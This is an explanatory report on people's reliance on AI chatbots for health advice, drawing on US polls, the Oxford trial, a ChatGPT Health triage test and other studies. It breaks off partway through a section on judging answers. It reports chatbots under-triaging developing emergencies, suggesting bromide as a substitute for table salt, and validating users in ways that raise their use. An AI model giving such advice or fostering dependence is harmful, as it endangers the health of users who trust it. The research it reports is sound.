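# Dependence on AI health advice and the engagement incentives that encourage it

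## What is dependence on AI health advice, and how common is it?

Dependence on AI health advice begins when asking a chatbot about health becomes a habit that a person finds hard to give up, or one that replaces their own judgement or other care. AI chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, and health is one of the most common topics. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, about health, according to a count by its maker, OpenAI, cited in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. They ask about symptoms, test results, medicines and whether to see a doctor. The answers cost little or nothing and arrive within seconds at any hour. The companies that run chatbots have commercial reasons to want people to return, so understanding dependence means looking at the products as well as the people who use them.

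An ordinary case helps to distinguish dependence from similar behaviour. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Mesquite, Texas, who takes weight-loss injections. When she has a question about a symptom, she asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor, and she typically consults it before booking an appointment. Suppose someone in her position feels sick the morning after an injection. She types in the symptom and reads that nausea is common and should pass. She asks whether she can still take her other tablets, reads that she can, and takes them. The next day she asks it a new question.

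All of this is *use*, which is what most polls count. Her *trust* is an attitude, the belief that the advice is accurate and well meant. *Reliance* is behaviour, and hers began when she took the tablets because of the reply. Trust and reliance don't always go together, since people act on advice they only half believe when nothing better is available late at night, and people who think highly of a chatbot may still ring the surgery. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, or using the chatbot where another source would serve better. If she has vomited for three days and is still asking the chatbot for advice, she is overrelying even if every reply is sensible. Someone who ignores a correct instruction to go to hospital makes the opposite mistake, *underreliance*. Good *calibration*, a match between how far she trusts the advice and how often it is right, would protect her from both.

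*Dependence* is habitual reliance that a person would find hard to give up, or that displaces their own judgement or other care. One or two exchanges cannot establish it, and the quality of the advice does not determine it. A person can depend on a chatbot that is nearly always right, while someone who overrelies once on a wrong answer about chest pain and never opens the app again is not dependent.

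### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge amount of text. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word from the conversation so far and adding it. Developers train it further, partly on people's judgements of which replies are better, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a text. Many chatbots now also search the web and draw on the pages they find. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, told Swenson and Sanders that he sees them as "a better entry portal into web search".

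This process often produces correct medical statements. But the model writes wrong statements in the same even, well-organised prose as correct ones, so readers can't spot the errors from the writing. The reply also depends on what the user thinks to include. Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford, told Michigan Public about two people in an experiment who described the same medical scenario to a chatbot in slightly different words. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room at once. The other left that phrase out, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay at home, though the condition was life-threatening. A doctor might have asked about the missing detail.

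Users usually cannot check a chatbot's health advice, whereas many of its errors in other areas show up quickly, as when faulty code crashes. Someone who could tell whether a headache needed a scan would have less reason to ask. In October 2025, half of American adults told Pew Research Center that they find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate. Most minor illnesses clear up by themselves, so bad advice about them often looks good afterwards. A missed cancer may take months or years to show, and by then people are unlikely to connect it with the chatbot's advice. Needless alarm is also hard to notice, because a person whom a chatbot has frightened into an unnecessary appointment comes home relieved and feels that it was right to go.

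### The health products of 2026

People had long asked general-purpose chatbots health questions before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space inside ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Health was already among the chatbot's most popular uses (Goldman, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records through b.well, a company that links the data of American healthcare providers, and can add information from Apple Health and wellness apps such as Function and MyFitnessPal (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*). The chatbot can then draw on their lab results, visit summaries and insurance documents (Medical Economics, 2026). Users can also connect wearable devices. OpenAI started with a waiting list. It does not intend the product to make formal diagnoses (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets*,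 2026).

Microsoft has a rival called Copilot Health. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, noted that by late March several large technology companies had launched products that invite people to connect or upload their records. A poll it published at the time found that 41% of those who had used AI for health in the past year, or 13% of all adults, had already put personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool. Of those who had done so, 65% said they worry about the privacy of such information.

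With a connected product, the user does not have to retype her health history. The product may also give her more reasons to ask questions, since a watch that records sleep and heart rate has new numbers every morning. This second effect is a guess, and the polls below do not separate users of connected products from everyone else.

### How many people ask, and why

The best figures come from five polls of American adults between October 2025 and June 2026. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports Pew Research Center's October poll, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports its June poll. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) gives the results of a poll by Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit organisations. KFF ran the other two polls,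 one in late winter and one in May, and published the May results in June (KFF, 2026).

| Poll | Adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | How often do you get health information from AI chatbots? | 22% at least sometimes |
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup), 27 October–22 December 2025 | over 5,500 | Did you use an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past 30 days? | 25% yes |
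| KFF, 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Did you seek information or advice about your physical or mental health from AI in the past year? | 32% yes |
| KFF, 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | How often do you use AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice? | 29% at least monthly |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew), 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Do you ever use AI chatbots for any of eight health reasons? | 34% for at least one |

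(The questions are shortened.) Some of the rise from 22% to 34% is probably growth, but much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the 22% in Pew's October poll excludes a further 18% who answered "rarely", so the same poll can yield 22% or 40%. KFF's two polls differ even more. In March, 32% had used AI for health in the past year, while in May about 60% were using it at least "occasionally". Habits do not change that much in ten weeks, but the May question set no time period and offered "occasionally" as an answer, which a person can choose after one or two searches.

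The polls also count different kinds of AI. Gallup included every kind of tool, and 55% of the people who had recently used AI for health named the AI summaries that appear in web searches. Pew's June poll asked its health questions only of people who had said they use chatbots, who made up 51% of adults according to Pew Research Center (2026). Someone who reads Google's summaries every week but never opens a chatbot would probably be counted in Gallup's poll but not asked Pew's health questions. Because Pew limited its questions this way, its results circulate both as shares of chatbot users and as shares of all adults. Half of chatbot users, or a quarter of all adults, ask what is causing a symptom.

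How often people use AI for health information matters more for dependence than how many use it at all, and KFF's May poll has the best figures. In KFF (2026), 7% of adults use it every day, 13% at least weekly, 9% at least monthly and 31% occasionally, while 41% never do. When KFF asked the same question in June 2024, 6% were daily users, so that share has barely changed, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Weekly users rose from 7% to 13% and occasional users from 19% to 31%. Almost all the growth over those two years was among people who use AI for health information less than daily.

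People most often use AI for health advice because they want quick answers. Among the past-year users KFF surveyed, 65% called wanting quick or immediate information a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health topics in private. Swenson and Sanders reported that about seven in ten of the recent users Gallup surveyed wanted quick answers, wanted additional information or were curious, and about four in ten wanted help outside business hours. In Pew's June poll, 18% of all adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about, and 22% said they do so because it costs little or nothing.

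A minority of users turn to chatbots to fill a gap in care. Among the users KFF surveyed, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The second figure rises to 38% among users under 30. In Gallup's poll, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Access to care matters when defining dependence because a chatbot can displace other care only if the user could have obtained it, and many of these users could not.

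Most people who ask a chatbot about their health still see professionals. Gallup found that 59% of recent users do their own research with AI before a visit, and 56% do so after one. In KFF's survey, 58% of past-year users with questions about physical health later followed up with a professional, compared with 42% of those with questions about mental health. Those who did not follow up did not necessarily go without care they needed. More than half of Gallup's recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, and few such questions call for an appointment.

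One Gallup question comes closer to measuring displacement. Gallup asked people whether, in the past 30 days, something they learned from AI had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen; the full wording is in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. Fourteen per cent of recent users said yes. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, but West Health (2026) puts the number of adults who use AI for health at 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million, so the two estimates seem to rest on different bases. The question measures reliance, but it doesn't distinguish wise decisions to stay at home from dangerous ones.

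In the same poll, reliance on AI health advice was only loosely tied to trust. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted its accuracy, but 14% had skipped a visit, so at least 10% of recent users skipped one without strong trust. Reported trust also varies between polls. In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information. Gallup offered a neutral answer, which a third of its users chose, and only 33% said they trusted the advice. In a Pew Research Center survey, 45% of people who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of lighter users. Use may raise confidence, or confident people may use chatbots more, and a poll taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

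There is less data from outside the United States. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* (Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 12,886 responses collected from 21 Arab countries in May 2024. Of the respondents who had heard of AI chatbots, 26.4% had used them for health, or 19% of the whole sample. Over half of these users had looked for information about taking medicines without consulting a physician. The researchers recruited through social media, and the percentages come from a young sample (median age 24) with an unusually high share of people working or studying in healthcare (40%).

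### From use to dependence

None of these numbers measures dependence. The 7% who ask every day must include people in the first weeks of a diagnosis, people tracking a diet, and parents of sick children, and many of them will stop asking when the need passes. Someone who asks only four times a year may still be unable to book an appointment without asking a chatbot first. To identify dependence, researchers have to learn what happens when the chatbot is unavailable, or what it has replaced.

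Psychologists usually try to measure dependence with a scale, a list of statements that people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Examples include "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". The researcher combines the ratings into a score, and a higher score means more dependence. Much of this work applies the symptoms of substance use disorder to chatbots, so the statements tend to cover absorption, distress and feeling unable to do without them. Some critics object that this approach treats ordinary heavy use as an illness.

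In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) compared such scales with users' own views of whether they are dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week, recruited through a newsletter for interns and through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Participants defined dependence on AI in their own words, said whether they felt dependent, and responded to statements from existing measures, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and the AI Dependence Scale. Seventy-four agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent.

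The 74 people who called themselves dependent agreed more with several statements than the other 216 did, but both groups' overall scores fell on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. On a four-point scale, the median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 in the first group and 1 in the second. For emotional dependence, both medians were 1, the lowest answer available.

Participants mostly described turning to the chatbot first with any question, saving effort, and relying on it to learn, make decisions and calm themselves, rather than craving it. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, and another listed health among the decisions they handed over to it. The self-described dependent users used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other group, but session length did not distinguish the groups. Milton and colleagues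 also asked about 15 design features, and only one clearly distinguished the groups. The self-described dependent users said that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use.

Milton and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the scales miss something. The mismatch could also arise because people use "dependent" loosely, as when they say they depend on their phones or their coffee, but the definition of dependence given earlier better supports Milton and colleagues' reading. That definition covers habits that are hard to give up and habits that displace a person's own judgement. Statements about distress and absorption can detect the first kind. But a person who has calmly stopped making decisions alone may feel no distress, at least while the chatbot is available, and will score low.

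The 74 make up about a quarter of the sample, but that share can't be applied to young people in general, because the study excluded anyone who uses chatbots less than weekly and did not choose its participants at random. Its questions were also about chatbots in general, not about health. None of these polls and studies measures how many people depend on AI for health advice. KFF's figure for daily users comes closest, but nobody has asked those users what they would do without the chatbot for a week.

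## Are people better off for asking an AI about their health?

Whether someone relies too much on a chatbot depends on how good its advice is and what they would have done without it. Someone who could have phoned a nurse loses something by taking a chatbot's mediocre advice instead, but the same advice may help someone who has no doctor and would otherwise have guessed.

Much of the research on this question concerns *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and from whom. *Under-triage* is advice to wait when the person needs care sooner, and *over-triage* is advice to seek care sooner than the problem requires. A more cautious chatbot usually under-triages less often and over-triages more often, so the two error rates should be considered together.

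### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people wake up with a bad headache, and 50 of them need urgent care. (These numbers are invented.) Using their own judgement, 30 of the 50 go to hospital and 20 stay at home. One in ten of the other 950 also goes, which makes 95 needless visits.

A cautious chatbot might recommend urgent care to 90% of those who need it and 20% of those who don't. If all 1,000 people use it and follow its advice, only 5 urgent cases stay at home, but 190 people go to hospital needlessly. In practice, some people describe the symptom badly or don't believe the reply. If 40% of the 1,000 fall back on their own judgement, 11 urgent cases stay at home and 152 people go to hospital needlessly. A more reassuring chatbot might recommend urgent care to half of those who need it and 4% of those who don't.

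| Who decides | Urgent cases missed (of 50) | Needless visits (of 950) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 20 | 95 | 885 |
| Cautious chatbot, everyone obeys | 5 | 190 | 805 |
| Cautious chatbot, 40% fall back on own judgement | 11 | 152 | 837 |
| Reassuring chatbot, everyone obeys | 25 | 38 | 937 |

The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. The reassuring chatbot is right most often even though it misses the largest number of urgent cases, because people who can safely stay at home outnumber the others 19 to 1. The cautious chatbot is right less often than people's own judgement but misses a quarter as many urgent cases.

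The cautious chatbot causes about six more needless visits than people's own judgement for each extra urgent case it catches. That trade-off is good if the 50 urgent patients have bleeding in the brain, but worse if "urgent" means they need care within two days and the emergency department is already full. Researchers have to measure what people do with and without a chatbot to know which row of the table describes real users.

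### How people fared with a chatbot in the Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues made that comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to act out. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

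Participants chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had in mind. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

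The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to go to hospital, and it isn't good, though it is well above the 20% expected from random guessing.

People using the same models did far worse. In each of the three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, and having a chatbot did not measurably change that.

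Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations from their trial, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. Across the whole trial, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the model had the full scenario.

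Participants then failed to use many of the correct suggestions. A relevant condition appeared in at least 65.7% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so in at least three conversations in ten the user left out a correct suggestion. The chatbots suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

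The models caused some of the failures. In one conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. In two others, it first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user typed in more details.

The trial may understate or overstate how well people do with a chatbot when they are actually ill. Participants received £2.25 each to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache can notice things a script leaves out and has a better reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened and in pain, which the trial did not reproduce. The trial also used common conditions that search engines handle well, so a chatbot may have more to offer with rare illnesses.

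Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested, so the 34.5% is not a reliable guide to how people would do with a chatbot of late 2026. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition nearly every time when given the full details of a case. Their scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. Simulated patients played by a language model did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results. A newer model would have to get more information from users and make its main advice harder to overlook.

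### What the ChatGPT Health test measured

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a product that people used in 2026, though no members of the public took part. The test ran from 9 to 11 January, within days of the product's launch. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone close to the patient had played the symptoms down, and whether care was hard to get, for a total of 960 replies.

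Each reply had to end in a single letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). Three physicians had settled the right letter beforehand. For half the scenarios they accepted either of two neighbouring letters, and there the chatbot nearly always gave an acceptable answer. The other half, with one right letter each, gave these results:

| Right answer | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
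|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that needed no doctor. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it puts "35%" and "48%" right after the word "failures", but those are the shares of *correct* answers.

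The figure for emergencies comes from 33 errors in 64 replies, which covered just two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested the chatbot on four emergencies with unmistakable signs (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and it chose the emergency room all 128 times. Pulse's headline, *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, is therefore much too broad. The errors came in emergencies that were still developing, where the patient could talk normally and the danger was what might happen over the next few hours.

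The over-triage figure also needs careful reading. It covers four complaints: a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. Any advice to see a doctor, even within a few weeks, counted as an error, though many people would think it reasonable to tell someone with rectal bleeding to book an appointment. Still, the chatbot over-triaged 34.4% of these cases when the prompt included reassuring test results and 95.3% when it included only symptoms, which are usually all that someone asking from home has.

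Two further results suggest that details with little medical meaning can change the advice. In the borderline scenarios, 3.3% of replies shifted without a remark playing down the symptoms, and 13.3% shifted with one. For a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, the product showed its crisis notice in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with them.

According to iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*, OpenAI replied that the test does not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which it designed for conversations in which users add context as they go. OpenAI's disclaimer about formal diagnoses doesn't rebut the study, because people will ask whether to go to the emergency room tonight, and that is a question of triage. Its point about conversation is better, because the researchers' prompt told the chatbot to use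 only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran the same 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances, through six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, these models under-triaged the two emergency scenarios in 17% of replies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's voice but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

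The free-text answers explain the jump. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically named the likely problem, told the patient to check glucose and ketones now and be seen that day, and added that she should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The graders had to turn this into one letter, and they often chose C. All the free-text "misses" were of this kind, and none recommended waiting longer than C allows. A physician who reviewed a sample of replies rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient belonged in the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues have a good case for emergency care in the version with test results, because it includes a raised carbon dioxide level, which in an asthma attack is a sign that breathing is starting to fail. But hardly anyone at home would have that result.

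The 51.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many real emergencies a chatbot misses. But the replication is only partly reassuring, because sixty per cent of the free answers made the decision to seek urgent care depend on something the user still had to check or report. A nurse on the telephone does this too, but waits for the answer and asks again. Someone using a chatbot has to take the reading, come back with it, and remember which number meant going to hospital, and the Oxford participants lost much of the correct advice in far simpler exchanges. A test that let the models ask questions and get answers before they were scored would be more informative than another test using single messages. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call it the most important experiment missing from this literature, including their own work.

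### Harm from incomplete advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined whole treatment plans rather than triage alone. They started from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each of 100 cases, specialists rated how much good or harm would come from taking or omitting dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. An error counted as severe only if all three raters said it was.

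In the latest version of the study, which includes models tested in mid-2026, the AI's plan could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Specialised clinical tools that look up medical references did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Omissions are particularly hard for a patient to catch because nothing on the screen is wrong. However, the automatic grader often counted a step as missing when the model had only implied it, so some of these errors would not have misled a sensible reader.

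Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI they evaluated did better. The comparison is useful, but it overstates the benefit of AI if applied to the public. The cases had already puzzled a doctor, so doing nothing was a bad idea far more often than it is for a cold or a sore back. Members of the public also rarely do nothing. They search the web, ask a pharmacist or wait a few days.

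The study includes a randomised experiment with 101 American physicians, which gives a hint of whether newer models fix the problem found in Oxford. The physicians wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4 than they did with conventional resources. Yet they left out many appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them, and they still scored below leading models working alone. Patients may well use even less of a model's good advice, since trained doctors should be better than anyone at spotting it.

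### Why an AI can outperform doctors and still not help patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a result in *Science* that seems to suggest the opposite. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts that works through a case in steps. It chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its hypotheses based on the results, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

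EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports two comparisons between Microsoft's system and physicians working individually. On 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while physicians managed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Neither comparison included specialist teams, but this AI is much better at diagnosing a patient from a case file than a generalist working alone.

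Microsoft's results don't conflict with the Oxford trial, because its simulation leaves out the patient. The simulation supplies findings from the case whenever MAI-DxO asks for them, whereas a patient at home may not know whether her neck is stiff in the way a doctor means, and may not mention it. A grader then reads MAI-DxO's diagnosis, but a patient would have to pick it out from two or three possibilities, believe it, and act on it. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, made a similar complaint about older tests that give the AI everything at once: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team's simulation improves on those tests by making the AI ask for information, but the answers still have none of a patient's uncertainty or omissions.

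An AI can also name a disease correctly but misjudge how long the patient can wait. In one of the replies that Ramaswamy and colleagues print, ChatGPT Health correctly recognised early or mild ketoacidosis but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. On a larger scale, the Oxford models identified relevant conditions in nearly 95% of answers but gave the right course of action in 56%.

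The comparison group also matters. Microsoft compared its AI with physicians, while the Oxford trial compared people who had a chatbot with people who had a search engine. A member of the public usually wants to know whether she will decide better with the chatbot than without it, and the AI could beat every physician in the *Science* study without improving her decision. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. That will test how well the system questions real people, but it won't show what they would do with the advice at home.

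### The man who swapped salt for bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of harm from AI health advice. A 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. Bromide, a common sedative a century ago, builds up in the body.

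The man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid and saw and heard things that were not there. When he tried to leave, the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

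The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide does replace chloride in some cleaning products, so he may have received an answer that was correct for cleaning but not for what he meant to ask.

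A single case like this can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest how it happens, but it can't show how often it happens or whether current models would repeat the mistake. It doesn't even establish that the chatbot made the difference, since a man already experimenting on himself might have found bromide through a search engine. The case is still useful because it exposes a danger that triage tests would miss, as nobody writes a triage scenario about a healthy man asking for a salt substitute. Even a rare error could affect many people, because 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. An error that harmed one in a million of them would harm 40 people every day.

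### Delayed care, extra visits and people without a doctor

There is little evidence about what happens to people's health after they ask an AI about it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025. Only 149 had human participants, and about half of those enrolled fewer than 100. The evidence was mainly ratings of chatbot output and people's own reports of what they thought or did, with little on high-stakes problems or long-term use.

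In a Gallup poll, 14% of recent users said they had skipped a visit because of AI, but that figure doesn't show whether chatbots delay care that people need. In the invented example, the reassuring chatbot prevents 57 needless visits and causes 5 more missed emergencies, and both effects would appear in a poll as skipped visits. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the people who stayed home and learn who later turned out to be seriously ill.

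The evidence on needless visits is mixed. ChatGPT Health's over-triage would cause many of them if everyone followed its advice. In the Oxford trial, though, chatbot users did not rate their problems as significantly more urgent than the control group did. According to Pulse, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, has warned of a different burden on GPs, who increasingly have to start consultations by correcting false information from AI. GPs are well placed to notice this, but they don't see the patients whom a chatbot correctly advised to stay at home, so their experience will overstate the harm to some degree.

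The case that AI health advice helps people is strongest for those who cannot easily see a doctor, a substantial minority of users in the surveys. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. Even mediocre advice can help someone who would otherwise guess. But most people without a doctor still have a search engine, and the Oxford study found that a search engine worked just as well as 2024 models for deciding what to do. Newer models may now be better than search engines, but it would take a trial with the public to show this.

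Advice to see a doctor also helps least when people can't get an appointment. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant change in the chatbot's triage when the prompt mentioned a barrier to care. That is right for an emergency, since a stroke is no less urgent for someone without insurance. But it also means the chatbot is just as likely to send someone with a sore throat to a doctor when the visit would cost her a day's wages. The cautious chatbot in the example causes six extra visits for each urgent case it catches. Those visits may be only a minor nuisance to people with good insurance, but they may give people without it a reason to stop following the advice.

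## Can people tell a wrong answer from a right one?

People benefit from a chatbot that is usually right only if they accept its good answers and notice the occasional bad one. Participants in the Oxford trial were poor at this, but they also faced other difficulties, such as describing the symptoms and remembering the reply. Other studies isolate this judgement by showing people a finished answer and asking whether they believe it.

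### How to measure the skill

Counting how many wrong answers a person catches is not enough, because someone who rejects everything catches them all. A fair measure needs two numbers. *H* is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Someone who cannot tell the difference accepts both kinds at the same rate, whether that rate is high or low. Psychologists combine the two numbers into a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

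d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 95% becomes about 1.64. A d′ of 0 means that a person accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, while someone who accepts 93% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 3.

The formula is based on a simple model of judgment. Each answer feels more or less plausible to the reader, who accepts it if that plausibility passes a threshold. Right answers feel more plausible on average, but some wrong answers feel more plausible than some right ones. A more suspicious reader has a higher threshold, which lowers both H and F. d′ measures how far apart right and wrong answers feel, so in this model it doesn't change when the threshold moves.

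Suppose a woman reads 100 chatbot answers, 90 of which are right. She accepts 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, so her d′ is 1.64 − 1.04, or about 0.6. The table compares her with three other invented readers.

| Reader | H | F | d′ | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Judged correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | none | 0 | 10 | 90 |
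| The woman in the example | 95% | 85% | 0.6 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 87 |
| Same skill, stricter | 73% | 50% | 0.6 | 24.4 | 5 | 70.6 |
| More skilled, equally strict | 92% | 50% | 1.4 | 7.3 | 5 | 87.7 |

The woman's effort seems wasted, because she judges 87 of the 100 answers correctly, while someone who accepts every answer gets 90. When a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a person who is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones has little to gain from trying, at least if every mistake counts the same.

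But some mistakes about health do more harm than others. Suppose one of the ten wrong answers is dangerous, such as advice to sleep off a bleed in the brain, and following it does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes. The reader who accepts everything then suffers the equivalent of 109 ordinary mistakes, and the woman in the example suffers 97. The stricter reader has the worst overall score but suffers only 79, because she has an even chance of rejecting the dangerous answer. She also rejects 24 sound answers, some of which may have told her to take a medicine or see a doctor. Only the more skilled reader catches as many errors without rejecting so many sound answers.

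### How well people did in two studies

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, measured something close to H and F. The researchers, led from the MIT Media Lab, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people read ten questions each, every one with an answer from either a doctor or the AI, without knowing which had written it.

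Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. If the low-accuracy answers count as wrong, participants' d′ was about 0.5, slightly lower than that of the woman in the example. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors'. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

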